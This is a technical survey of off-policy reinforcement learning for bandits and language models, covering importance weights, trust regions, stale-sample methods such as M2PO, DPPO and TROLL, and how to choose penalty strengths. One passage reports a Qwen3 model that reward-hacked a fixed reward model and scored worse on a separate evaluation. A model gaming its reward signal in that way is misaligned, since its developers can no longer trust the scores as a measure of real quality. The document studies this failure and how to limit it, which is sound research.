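Suppose a log has 500 records of two actions. The common action succeeds half the time, both in the log and in truth. The behaviour policy μ takes the rare action 1% of the time, so it appears five times, and by luck four of those records are successes. Its true success rate is 40%. An optimiser now raises the rare action's probability by a factor of 1.2 in each update, always using the same 500 records:

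| Updates | Probability of rare action | χ² from μ | Effective sample size | IPS estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0 | 500 | 0.503 | 0.499 |
| 10 | 6.2% | 0.27 | 393 | 0.519 | 0.494 |
| 15 | 15.4% | 2.1 | 161 | 0.546 | 0.485 |
| 20 | 38.3% | 14 | 33 | 0.615 | 0.462 |
| 25 | 95.4% | 90 | 5.5 | 0.786 | 0.405 |

Each update moves at most 16% of the probability, but the final estimate depends on five records. If the policy had collected 500 new records after update 15, about 77 would have contained the rare action, enough to show that its success rate was far from 80%.

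The effect of the penalty depends on which policy the divergence is measured from. If the optimiser maximises the estimate minus 0.1 times the χ² divergence from μ, it raises the rare action's probability to 2.5% and stops there, however many updates it makes. If the divergence is measured from the previous policy instead, the probability rises to 2.5% on the first update, then to 6%, 15%, 34% and 67%, and reaches 100% on the sixth.

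Zhang and Tan (2024), in *An Implicit Trust Region Approach to Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two anchors. They note that an earlier method, BPPO, applied PPO directly to offline data with excellent results but without theoretical justification. They also argue that a fixed anchor alone is not enough, because the policy can wander within the permitted region without improving. Their lower bound uses the current policy's advantages but the log's states, and its penalty is proportional to

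√( KL_max(π‖π_k) · KL_avg(π‖μ) )

where π_k is the current policy. The first divergence is the largest in any state and the second is an average over the logged states. Their method adds a multiple of log(π/μ) to the reward, which they prove is equivalent to applying two penalties:

τα·KL(π‖π_k) + (1 − τ)α·KL(π‖μ)

For a single decision with fixed reward estimates r̂, we can work out where these updates end. Setting π_{k+1} = π_k gives

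π(a) ∝ μ(a) e^( r̂(a)/((1 − τ)α) )

Only the fixed anchor's share of the penalty, (1 − τ)α, affects the final policy. The moving anchor slows convergence to it. In the two-action example with α = 0.1, the rare action's probability ends at 17% if τ = 0, 80% if τ = 0.5 and 100% if τ = 1.

Zhang and Tan report competitive results on D4RL. Their analysis also shows that the moving anchor averages value errors over past updates, which reduces the effect of a single large error. But averaging does not remove an error that comes from the log, because that error recurs in every update.

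Taking only one step also prevents drift. In *Value Enhancement of Reinforcement Learning via Efficient and Robust Trust Region Optimization*, Shi, Qi and colleagues (2023) start from a policy learned by another offline algorithm, estimate the surrogate from the log and make a single constrained update. They designed the method for health data from mobile devices. But the starting policy may already be far from the data, and their theory assumes that the log covers every action in every state.

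*Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region* (2022) points out that TRPO's guarantee of improvement generally fails if the trust region is centred on a policy other than the one that collected the data. It adds a second trust region around another policy and proves that this particular combination preserves the guarantee.

### Ratios in a large vocabulary

When PPO trains a language model, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the ratio is a poor measure of change when there are over 100,000 possible tokens:

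| Token | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved | PPO with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | Clips |
| Common | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Allows |

The change in the common token moves about 19 times as much probability. The total variation distance is half the average of |w − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy, and PPO in effect estimates this average from a single token.

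Qi and colleagues also derive a bound for language models, where training usually gives one reward R for the whole response and does not discount it. TRPO's bound is useless here because it becomes infinite at γ = 1. Let μ be the policy that generated the responses, w_t the ratio at token t and T the maximum length. Then

V(π) − V(μ) = L′ − Δ

L′ = E_μ[ R Σ_t (w_t − 1) ]

Δ = E_μ[ R Σ_t (w_t − 1)(1 − Π_{j>t} w_j) ]

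L′ is the surrogate. Each term of the error Δ multiplies the change at one token by the change in everything after it. If R_max is the largest absolute reward and D̄ is the expected sum of the total variation distances along a response, Δ is at most

2R_max T(T − 1)D_max² and at most 4R_max D̄

The first limit grows with the number of pairs of tokens. With R_max = 1 and 1,000 tokens, moving 0.1% of the probability at each token gives a limit of 2, which is the largest possible difference in reward. The second limit is tighter when changes are concentrated. If only one token's distribution changes, by 0.1, the first limit is about 20,000 and the second is 0.4. The second limit restricts how much harm an update can do, but it can never guarantee an improvement, because L′ itself can't exceed 2R_max D̄.

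Their method, DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimisation), blocks a token's gradient when it would push the ratio further from 1 and the divergence D at that token already exceeds a threshold. Calculating D over the whole vocabulary would take too much memory, so the simplest versions use either |π(a) − μ(a)| for the sampled token a, or the KL divergence between the two policies with all other tokens grouped into one outcome. Like PPO's ratio, both would miss the change in the three-action example, because the sampled action's probability stays the same. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens would detect it, but performed about the same in their tests.

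### How DPPO performed

Qi and colleagues first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Two methods without a trust region collapsed, while DPPO came close to 100%. To find the cause, they modified one of the unstable methods to block only updates that penalised a token whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilised training, even though such updates made up at most 0.5% of the total.

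The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters, so either set could serve as the anchor from which DPPO measures divergence. In tests, training was stable when the anchor was the generating software's probabilities and collapsed when it was the training software's recomputed ones. This agrees with the theory, which requires the anchor to be the policy that produced the data.

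In five larger experiments, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and finished with higher scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. GRPO uses PPO's clipping but computes each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the average reward for several responses to the same prompt.

These results support relaxing the limit on rare tokens more clearly than tightening it on common ones. In four of the five experiments, the total-variation version had a threshold of 0.2, which would allow the drop from 0.99 to 0.80. Any token whose probability falls by more than 0.2 must have a ratio below 0.8, so this version never blocks a decrease that GRPO's clipping would allow. The KL version, with a threshold of 0.05, blocks the drop from 0.99 to 0.80 and allows the rare token's increase. Both versions did well. In a separate test, removing GRPO's clipping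 only for tokens with probabilities below 10% also made training substantially more efficient.

DPPO does not prevent over-optimisation of a learned reward. Qi and colleagues used it to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against a fixed reward model, then evaluated the result on AlpacaEval, adjusting for response length. After 150 steps, the DPPO-trained model won 80.9% of comparisons, against 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% before training. By step 450, its score from the reward model had risen from 51 to 70, but later versions did worse on AlpacaEval, which they attribute to reward hacking. The trust region limited the updates throughout and the model kept generating new responses, but the same reward model scored them all, so its errors went uncorrected.

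### TROLL's exact projection

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, constrain the whole distribution at each token. If the KL divergence between the updated distribution π̃ and the old one exceeds a limit, TROLL replaces π̃ in the training objective with the closest distribution that satisfies the limit:

π(a) ∝ π_old(a)^(η/(1+η)) · π̃(a)^(1/(1+η))

A one-dimensional search finds the η that meets the limit exactly. Suppose the old model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and an update would move both to 50%. With a limit of 0.05, the projection returns about 79% and 21%. PPO discards the gradient of a clipped token, whereas TROLL calculates gradients through the projection, so constrained tokens still contribute to learning.

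The network's own output can still lie outside the limit, and people eventually use that output. TROLL therefore adds a term that pulls the output towards the projection. To save memory, it keeps at most 64 tokens at each position. Usually 5 to 10 tokens cover 99.999% of the probability, so the approximation error is small.

Becker and colleagues compared TROLL with clipping in five training methods that differ mainly in how they calculate advantages. The table gives the share of mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved, on held-out problems from the training collection and on a set of other tests:

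| Method | Held-out, clipping | Held-out, TROLL | Other tests, clipping | Other tests, TROLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0% | 69.1% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| Dr. GRPO | 65.3% | 67.4% | 54.9% | 54.6% |
| PPO | 60.2% | 71.5% | 50.8% | 59.1% |
| GSPO | 0.0% | 70.6% | 0.0% | 58.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 72.8% | 52.0% | 57.8% |

On the other tests, TROLL scored slightly higher than clipping when used with GRPO and slightly lower when used with Dr. GRPO. The difference was largest for GSPO because training with clipping collapsed. TROLL constrained roughly as many tokens as clipping did, so its advantage does not come simply from constraining more tokens. A tighter KL limit slowed learning without changing the final result, while a looser one reduced the success rate.

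Becker and colleagues tested TROLL on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Neither they nor Qi and colleagues compared it with DPPO. TROLL measures divergence from the latest policy, whereas the standard KL penalty in RLHF measures it from a fixed reference. The TROLL experiments used mathematics and programming tasks with automatically checked answers, so they don't show how TROLL would perform with a learned reward that the policy can exploit.

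## Training language models on stale samples

A trust region limits how far each update can move the model from the policy that generated the data, but in language-model training that policy may be hundreds of updates old. A sample's staleness is the number of updates made since the policy that generated it. Using stale samples speeds up training, but it also makes the importance weights more extreme, and the model's accuracy can rise for a while and then collapse.

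### Where the mismatch comes from

Generating responses is slow, so developers usually produce a large batch and divide it among several updates. With four updates per batch, a common choice, the last update uses samples that are three updates old.

Responses also vary greatly in length, and a system that waits for the longest one leaves many processors idle. Asynchronous systems generate new responses while the model trains on earlier ones. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with software tools. This took 420 GPU-hours when generation and training alternated, and 169 when they overlapped. In their system the model can change partway through a response, so one response may contain tokens from several versions of the model.

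Even without any delay, the small differences between the generating and training software's probabilities cause some mismatch. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, separate the two sources of mismatch:

log w = [log π_now − log π_then] + [log π_then − log μ]

π_then is the model version that generated the response, as the training software computes it, and μ is the distribution that the generating software actually used. The first bracket comes from the updates since then, and the second comes from the mismatch between the two programs. This mismatch can be larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because the two programs may send the same token to different subnetworks. In the tool-use task from *Stable Asynchrony*, the effective sample size was only 55% of the batch even with no delay.

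Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. An automatic checker usually marks each response right or wrong, and the advantage of response i is

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group of responses to the same prompt. If two of eight responses are correct, those two get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Every token in a response has the same advantage.

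### How small differences add up

Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, derive the exact weight for each token's gradient. For token t it is the prefix ratio

w_1 × w_2 × … × w_t

which compares how likely the two policies are to produce the whole text up to that point. Later tokens don't enter, because the exact advantage already averages over them. GRPO uses only w_t, so like TRPO's surrogate it ignores the change in the chance of reaching that point.

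If every per-token ratio in a response is 1.001, the product is 2.7 after 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 after 10,000. If every ratio is 0.999, the product after 10,000 tokens is about 0.00005. PPO doesn't clip any of these per-token ratios, because they are well inside its usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2.

Real ratios fall on both sides of 1, but their fluctuations still compound across tokens. Suppose the log ratios are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.02, so that a typical ratio differs from 1 by about 2%. The mean squared weight is then e^0.0004 for one token and e^4, or about 55, for 10,000 tokens, so a batch of 512 responses of that length has an effective sample size of about 9. Lei and colleagues note that responses often exceed 10,000 tokens.

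### Learning from samples 256 updates old

In *Prosperity before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) trained six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using responses generated at least 256 updates earlier, or by the original model during the first 256 updates. GRPO learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy on these stale responses than on fresh ones. Without clipping, accuracy on stale responses rose well above that of clipped training and sometimes matched training on fresh responses, but then it collapsed. The rise before the collapse shows that the stale responses contained useful information that clipping had discarded.

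To find out what clipping removes, they examined 90 million tokens from one run. Tokens whose ratios were further from 1 tended to have higher entropy, meaning the model spread probability across many possible next tokens. Other studies have found that models learn most from such tokens.

Their method, M2PO (second-moment trust policy optimisation), limits the average squared log-ratio:

M₂ = (1/N) Σ_i (log w_i)²

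They chose this over the usual estimate of the KL divergence, which averages −log w, because positive and negative terms can cancel. Two tokens with ratios of 2 and 0.5 give an estimated KL of zero, but an M₂ of 0.48. For each batch, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Select the tokens whose update would push the ratio further from 1. These have a positive advantage and a ratio above 1, or a negative advantage and a ratio below 1.
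2. Compute M₂ over the selected tokens.
3. While M₂ exceeds 0.04, remove the token with the largest squared log-ratio and compute M₂ again.
4. Update the model by maximising the average of wA, counting the removed tokens as zero.

The threshold of 0.04 corresponds to a typical log-ratio of 0.2, which is close to PPO's limits. But the threshold applies to the average, so some extreme ratios can remain. Suppose that 990 selected tokens have a ratio of 1.1 and ten have a ratio of 10. M₂ is then 0.062. The algorithm stops after removing five of the ten extreme tokens, which lowers M₂ to 0.036, whereas PPO would clip all ten.

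M2PO constrains the second moment of the logarithms of the importance weights, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as constraining the second moment of the weights themselves, which would be 1 + χ². In the example, the average of (w − 1)² over the remaining tokens is 0.42, more than ten times M₂. For ratios near zero, the squared log-ratio is instead larger than (w − 1)². A ratio of 0.0001 contributes 85 to the sum of squared log-ratios but only 1 to the sum of (w − 1)², so M2PO removes such tokens much sooner than a χ² limit would.

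A theorem connects the two quantities. If every ratio lies between 1/R and R, then

χ² ≤ R² M₂

because |w − 1| is at most R·|log w| in that range. With M₂ = 0.04, the bound is 0.09 for R = 1.5 and 4 for R = 10. M2PO sets no limit on R, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a small χ² in practice. It also applies to single tokens. A χ² of 0.04 at every token would make the mean squared prefix ratio 1.04^100, or about 50, after only 100 tokens.

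In the experiments, M2PO discarded far fewer tokens than clipping. On the 32-billion-parameter model, GRPO clipped 1.22% of tokens when the samples were stale, whereas M2PO removed 0.06%, about the same as the 0.05% that GRPO clipped with fresh samples. The table gives the average accuracy on eight mathematics tests, where "fresh" means a staleness of 0 to 3. GSPO, explained below, clips whole responses:

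| Model | GRPO, fresh | GRPO, stale | GSPO, stale | M2PO, stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 22.6% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 44.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 30.1% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 43.2% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | – | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | – | 52.6% |

M2PO with stale samples matched or beat GRPO with fresh ones on five of the six models and came within half a point on the other. The table has no results for M2PO with fresh samples, so it doesn't show how much accuracy M2PO loses to staleness. Each score comes from the checkpoint with the best average on the same eight tests, so the optimizer's curse raises all the scores somewhat. The threshold needed little tuning, since accuracy fell only when the threshold was extremely small or so large that training collapsed.

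Other groups have had mixed results with M2PO. Lei and colleagues found it a close second to their own method. Huang, Zhang and colleagues used the recommended threshold but found it unstable with a maximum staleness of only 12. It sometimes removed nearly every token, and accuracy fell sharply. Their batches mixed samples of different ages, and they deliberately used older processors on which the software mismatch is larger. The number of updates is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be to train on a set of stale samples.

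### Responses the model has learned to avoid

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, used each batch for 1,024 updates. With ratio limits of 0.8 and 1.2, training was stable but accuracy levelled off early. With limits of 0 and 5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed. They looked for the tokens responsible and found that, before the collapse, the average ratio fell sharply for tokens in responses with negative advantages. In stable runs it stayed near 1.

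They then removed different groups of tokens from these responses. They called a token a trigger if its ratio was below a tiny threshold, such as 0.0001. Removing only the triggers did not prevent the collapse, but removing the other tokens after the first trigger did, even when the triggers stayed in.

The prefix ratio explains this result. If a trigger has a ratio of 0.0001 and the next token has a ratio of 0.9, GRPO gives the next token a weight of 0.9. If the earlier ratios are no more than 1, the exact weight is at most 0.00009. GRPO therefore keeps adjusting what the model would do after a passage it would almost never write. The trigger itself hardly affects the update because its weight is so small.

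Their method, μ-GRPO, drops any response with a negative advantage that contains a trigger, and uses the wider limits of 0 and 5. (The μ in the name is the number of updates per batch, not the behaviour policy.) The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics tests and the total training time:

| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per batch | GRPO, 1,024 | M2PO, 1,024 | μ-GRPO, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
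| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6%, 22.7 h | 18.3%, 19.3 h | 21.4%, 21.3 h | 22.9%, 18.6 h |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3%, 23.7 h | 41.8%, 17.9 h | 46.8%, 20.2 h | 48.0%, 18.1 h |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5%, 20.5 h | 25.5%, 13.3 h | 28.1%, 24.2 h | 29.7%, 12.4 h |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3%, 58.2 h | 41.2%, 23.6 h | 50.1%, 49.7 h | 48.2%, 25.9 h |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1%, 61.9 h | 60.2%, 54.5 h | 67.8%, 68.3 h | 68.6%, 51.3 h |

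μ-GRPO was faster than ordinary GRPO on every model and at least as accurate on four of the five. Fresh samples still helped. When Tian and colleagues ran 4,096 updates on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from a single batch instead of four, accuracy fell from 48.0% to 45.7%.

### Using the prefix ratio

If the missing prefix ratio causes the trouble, the obvious remedy is to put it back. Lei and colleagues tried this with samples 64 to 79 updates old. They compared it with other ways of combining the ratios, limiting the resulting weight to between 0 and 5 each time. The version that ignores the prefix is an existing method called CISPO:

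| Weight for token t | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Product of all ratios up to t | 52.7% |
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios up to t | 54.0% |
| Ratio at t only | 56.6% |
| Geometric mean of the ratios up to t | 57.3% |
| Ratio at t times the smallest earlier ratio | 58.3% |

The theoretically correct product did worst, probably because it is so noisy. The paper's own method, MinPRO, did best. It replaces the product with the smallest ratio among the earlier tokens. After a trigger token with a ratio of 0.0001, MinPRO reduces the weight of every later token by a factor of at least 10,000, much as the product would. But it misses gradual drift. If 1,000 tokens in a row have a ratio of 0.99, the product is about 0.00004, while the smallest ratio is still 0.99. Even so, MinPRO's accuracy was 57.2% with samples 256 to 271 updates old, about a point lower than with fresher samples.

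Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, use the prefix ratio r to decide when to clip. They measure its distance from 1 by

φ(r) = r − 1 − log r

which is never negative. Since r has mean 1 under μ, the mean of φ(r) is exactly the KL divergence from μ to π over prefixes of that length. EPIC's limit on φ grows in proportion to the length of the prefix, and is looser for prefixes that μ considered unlikely. If μ gave each token a probability of 0.8, the ratio can rise by about 7% at the first token. By token 100 the prefix ratio can reach about 1.9, an average increase of only 0.6% per token.

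Li, Wu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with eight updates per batch. Over three runs, EPIC averaged 39.3% on four mathematics tests, compared with 28.7% for GRPO and 32.8% for GSPO. EPIC's training objective multiplies each advantage by the t-th root of the prefix ratio to keep the weights small, so it doesn't follow the exact formula either.

### Adjusting the limits and the step size

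GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) assigns one ratio to the whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios, and clips all the tokens together. In the earlier example where every ratio is 1.001, a response of 10,000 tokens has a true weight of about 22,000 but a GSPO ratio of only 1.001. Lei and colleagues set GSPO's limits at 0.998 and 1.002, and even these very tight limits would not clip the response. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 clip individual tokens, while Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld use GSPO.

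Other methods set different limits on increases and decreases in probability. BAPO adjusts the upper and lower limits separately during training so that responses with negative advantages don't dominate the updates. A simpler method raises only the upper limit. In the EPIC experiments, GRPO averaged 28.7% with its standard limits and 34.0% with a higher upper limit, but the two figures come from separate comparisons.

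Yang and colleagues tighten the limits for the tokens with the largest mismatch. Their method, SAT, finds the 90th percentile q of |log w| in each batch. For tokens above it, SAT multiplies the distance between 1 and the clipping limit by

1 / (1 + (log w / q)²)

If q is 0.05 and a token has a log-ratio of 0.1, the upper limit drops from 1.2 to 1.04. The token's ratio is about 1.105, so SAT blocks any further increase. SAT moves only the limit on the side of 1 where the ratio already lies, and updates that bring the ratio back towards 1 still count.

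They tested SAT on a mixture-of-experts model that received new parameters either after every training step or after every eight steps. With updates every eight steps, both GRPO and GSPO eventually collapsed. The best result came from combining SAT with GSPO and routing replay, which makes the training software use the same subnetworks as the generating software. It solved 34.8% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, compared with 33.1% for GSPO and routing replay without SAT. AIME has 30 problems and the model attempted each one eight times, so the difference is about four correct answers out of 240.

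SAT restricts tokens with unusual ratios, whereas M2PO is designed to keep as many of them as possible. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that neither rule identifies the harmful tokens precisely, because a token with an ordinary ratio can be harmful if it follows an unlikely prefix.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues reduce the size of the whole update when the weights become uneven. Their method, VCPO (variance controlled policy optimisation), gives each response its full weight up to a cap of 8, and multiplies the learning rate by

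√( effective sample size / its value with fresh samples )

A fourfold drop in the effective sample size therefore halves the step. VCPO also subtracts a baseline b from the rewards, chosen to minimise the variance of the gradient:

b = Σ w_i² ‖g_i‖² R_i / Σ w_i² ‖g_i‖²

where g_i is the gradient of the log-probability of response i. Responses with large weights and large gradients add the most noise, so they count most in the baseline.

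A model trained using VCPO with a maximum staleness of 10 solved 71.6% of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 72.0% for one trained on fresh samples, and its training used 31% fewer GPU-hours. VCPO remained stable with a maximum staleness of 128. Lowering the learning rate tenfold throughout training also improved stability, but the model learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy. A small KL penalty lowered the peak accuracy and didn't prevent the collapse.

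### Training without the ratio

All these methods rely on importance ratios in some form. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, argue that training does not need them. In GRPO, the ratio multiplies each token's gradient and also determines which tokens to clip. The team removed one role at a time while training a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a number puzzle, with two updates per batch. Removing the multiplication made almost no difference. Removing the clipping made training unstable, although a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO remained stable without it.

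With one update per batch, the ratio is always 1, so clipping never happens. GRPO improved at first and then collapsed, even with a small KL penalty.

Their alternative is LGPO (likelihood-gated policy optimisation), which ignores a response if the current model already finds it very likely. The reasoning starts from a token with probability p. Changing that probability by a small amount δ changes the KL divergence by at least about

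δ² / (2p(1 − p))

For the same δ, the formula's value is 25 times as large at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. LGPO skips responses whose average log-probability per token is above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 86%. The value is also large when p is close to zero, but skipping unlikely responses as well brought no benefit.

LGPO remained stable with one update per batch. With four updates, it averaged 26.0% on mathematics tests for one model and 34.0% for another, compared with 25.5% and 33.0% for GRPO. It also took about 18% less time than the usual version of GRPO, because it doesn't recompute the old model's probabilities. These experiments involve very little staleness, so they don't show that LGPO could replace the ratio when samples are hundreds of updates old.

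### What causes the collapse

Collapse may occur because the optimiser exploits errors in its estimate of the policy's value, as it does in offline bandits. The estimate computed from stale samples would then keep rising while the reward on new samples fell. Noisy or biased gradients could also cause collapse by pushing the model in a bad direction without raising the estimate.

The evidence suggests that a biased gradient caused the collapse. Removing the most strongly avoided tokens did not prevent it, but removing the ordinary-looking tokens after them did. GRPO leaves out the prefix ratio, which would have given those later tokens almost no weight in the gradient. Propensity overfitting is a less likely explanation, although the falling ratios that Tian and colleagues found in responses with negative advantages do look like a policy avoiding logged actions with negative rewards. An over-optimised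 reward model can be ruled out, because the rewards come from automatic checks of the answers.

Noise matters as well as bias. Using the full prefix ratio removes most of this bias, but it did worse than ignoring the prefix in Lei and colleagues' comparison. Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that the effective sample size fell before the KL divergence jumped and the reward dropped. This order doesn't prove that noise caused the collapse, because the effective sample size also falls when the model moves away from its old version for other reasons. Their run with a low learning rate was also more stable, even though its effective sample size was similar. Their separate tests of the adaptive learning rate and the baseline are better evidence that noise played a role, since each improved stability.

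The training collapse that Zhang and colleagues reported with one update per batch is hard to explain as exploitation of importance weights, because every weight in the objective was 1. There may still have been a mismatch, though. Each weight is a ratio of two probabilities from the training software, so it stays at 1 even if the generating software used different probabilities. In Qi and colleagues' experiments with DPPO, training collapsed when they measured divergence from recomputed probabilities, which suggests that this hidden mismatch can matter.

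Overall, the experiments point more strongly to unstable gradients, caused by both bias and noise, than to exploitation of the value estimate. A direct test of exploitation would check whether the importance-weighted estimate on stale responses keeps rising while the reward on fresh responses falls.

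## Choosing the strength of the penalty

Every penalty described so far has a coefficient that sets how strongly it holds the policy near the data. The optimiser can still exploit errors in the estimate if the coefficient is too small, but if it is too large, the result stays close to the behaviour policy and improves little on it. The right value depends on the size of the errors, which we can't measure directly from the log.

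Suppose doctors chose treatment A for 400 patients, B for 95 and C for five. In the log, A succeeded 50% of the time, B 60% and C 80%. The rates for A and B are accurate, but C was lucky and its true rate is 40%. An optimiser maximises the estimated success rate minus β times the χ² divergence from the doctors' policy:

| β | A | B | C | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' policy | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.522 | 0.518 |
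| 0.1 | 71% | 26% | 2% | 0.534 | 0.524 |
| 0.02 | 36% | 56% | 8% | 0.580 | 0.548 |
| 0.011 | 0% | 86% | 14% | 0.627 | 0.573 |
| 0.005 | 0% | 76% | 24% | 0.648 | 0.552 |
| 0.002 | 0% | 48% | 53% | 0.705 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.800 | 0.400 |

Always choosing B would be worth 0.6. With β = 0.1, the policy gets less than a tenth of that possible gain. With β = 0.002, it does worse than the doctors. Excess caution is the harder mistake to notice, because the new policy performs about as well as the old one.

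### Tuning by the estimated value

The estimated value rises all the way down the table, and this is true of any penalty D. Let π₁ be the best policy for a coefficient β₁ and π₂ the best for a smaller coefficient β₂. Then

V̂(π₁) − β₁D(π₁) ≥ V̂(π₂) − β₁D(π₂)

V̂(π₂) − β₂D(π₂) ≥ V̂(π₁) − β₂D(π₁)

Adding these gives (β₁ − β₂)(D(π₂) − D(π₁)) ≥ 0, so π₂ is at least as far from the data as π₁. The second line then implies that V̂(π₂) ≥ V̂(π₁). Choosing β by the training estimate therefore favours the weakest penalty considered.

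Comparing settings on a fresh log helps, but not enough. With 500 new records, IPS would still wrongly rank β = 0.001 above β = 0.011 about 23% of the time, because the comparison depends on roughly five records of treatment C. Trying more settings creates more chances for such an error.

*Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning* measured how tuning affects a policy's true value in a simulation with ten actions, 1,000 training records and 1,000 validation records. One of the settings controlled how strongly the policy favoured actions with high predicted rewards. An automatic search tried 1,000 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest IPS estimate on the validation records. Across 25 runs, the estimate climbed steadily as the search progressed, but the true value did not improve when the logging policy was mediocre. When the logging policy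 was good, the search started from it and ended at a significantly worse policy.

In that last case, the adaptive search used in the main experiments did worse than random search. It concentrates on settings similar to earlier high scorers, so it sampled badly overestimated settings more often and reached higher validation estimates but lower true values. The paper proposes a more conservative validation objective, though users must still choose how conservative to make it, and a penalty that favours imitation. It reports that these changes help most where the usual procedure does worse than the logging policy.

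### Values from theory

Theorems often supply an ideal coefficient, but it depends on something the analyst doesn't know. For χPO, let ε be the typical error of the learned reward on μ's responses and C be 1 + χ² for the policy we want to match. Without its constants, the earlier bound on the loss is

ε√C + βC + ε²/β

The βC term is the loss from excess caution, and ε²/β is the loss from over-optimisation. The ideal β is again ε/√C, but C depends on which good policy the data cover. Huang and colleagues give a default, β = ε, that does not require knowing C, but the bound then grows in proportion to C instead of √C. With ε = 0.01 and C = 25, the bound is 0.15 for the ideal β and 0.31 for the default.

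Huang and colleagues also prove that, for policies derived from a suitable class of reward models, a single β achieves the better rate against every comparison policy. They say it is unclear how to choose this β from data, because it depends on every policy's coverage and true value. Even the default requires ε, and the theoretical formula for ε involves the size of the policy class, which has no useful value for a large neural network. A method that tolerates a poor choice of β is therefore valuable, and this tolerance was χPO's main advantage over DPO in the summarisation tests.

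For a proxy reward that correlates with the true one, the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues gives the coefficient of the √χ² penalty as

λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy, which is easy to measure, and r is the unknown correlation. A correlation of 0.5 gives λ = 0.87σ, 0.8 gives 0.6σ and 0.99 gives 0.14σ.

If the designer assumes the worst and sets λ = σ, no policy scores higher than the base policy. This is because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average proxy reward by more than σ√χ², which is the size of the penalty at λ = σ. To do better, the designer needs some evidence about the correlation r. If people can rate a sample of the base policy's behaviour by the true goal, the designer can estimate r from their ratings. With 100 ratings and a true correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be about 0.04 for roughly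 normal data, which is accurate enough to put λ near 0.6σ. Laidlaw and colleagues instead tried values of λ from σ down to 0.01σ, and to 0.0001σ for language models, and selected the best by true reward.

### Requiring an improvement over the behaviour policy

Confidence bounds replace the penalty coefficient with a failure probability δ, which is easier to interpret. High-confidence policy improvement (Thomas et al., 2015) uses one part of the log to search for a candidate policy and the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on its value. If the bound is below a required level, such as the behaviour policy's value, the old policy stays in place. The search doesn't use the records that the bound is computed from, so the bound only has to cover one candidate.

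The drawback of loose bounds is that they can lead to real improvements being rejected. Suppose the news site from earlier sections reserves 5,000 of its 10,000 records for the test, with δ = 0.05. The near-copy of μ has an estimated click rate of 6%, but its empirical Bernstein lower bound is only 4.7%, so the site keeps μ, whose click rate is 5%. The policy that picks among ten popular articles has an estimate of 9% and a lower bound of 3.7%, so the site rejects it too. With a normal approximation, the bounds would be 5.4% and 6.8%, and the site would accept both policies. But the approximation has no guarantee and can fail badly when a few records have very large weights.

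*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB; Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) applies the comparison with the old policy to individual decisions. It aims for a policy that, with high probability, performs at least as well as the baseline that collected the data. Where the log has fewer than N records of an action in a given state, SPIBB copies the baseline's probability for that action. It optimises freely over the remaining actions.

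In the example with three treatments and N = 50, SPIBB keeps C at 1% and gives the other 99% to B. This policy's true value is 0.598, higher than any β in the table achieves, because SPIBB can restrict C without also restricting B. The threshold N still has to be chosen, but in this example any value from 6 to 95 gives the same result. With N = 5 or less, SPIBB always chooses C, and with N above 95 it returns the doctors' policy.

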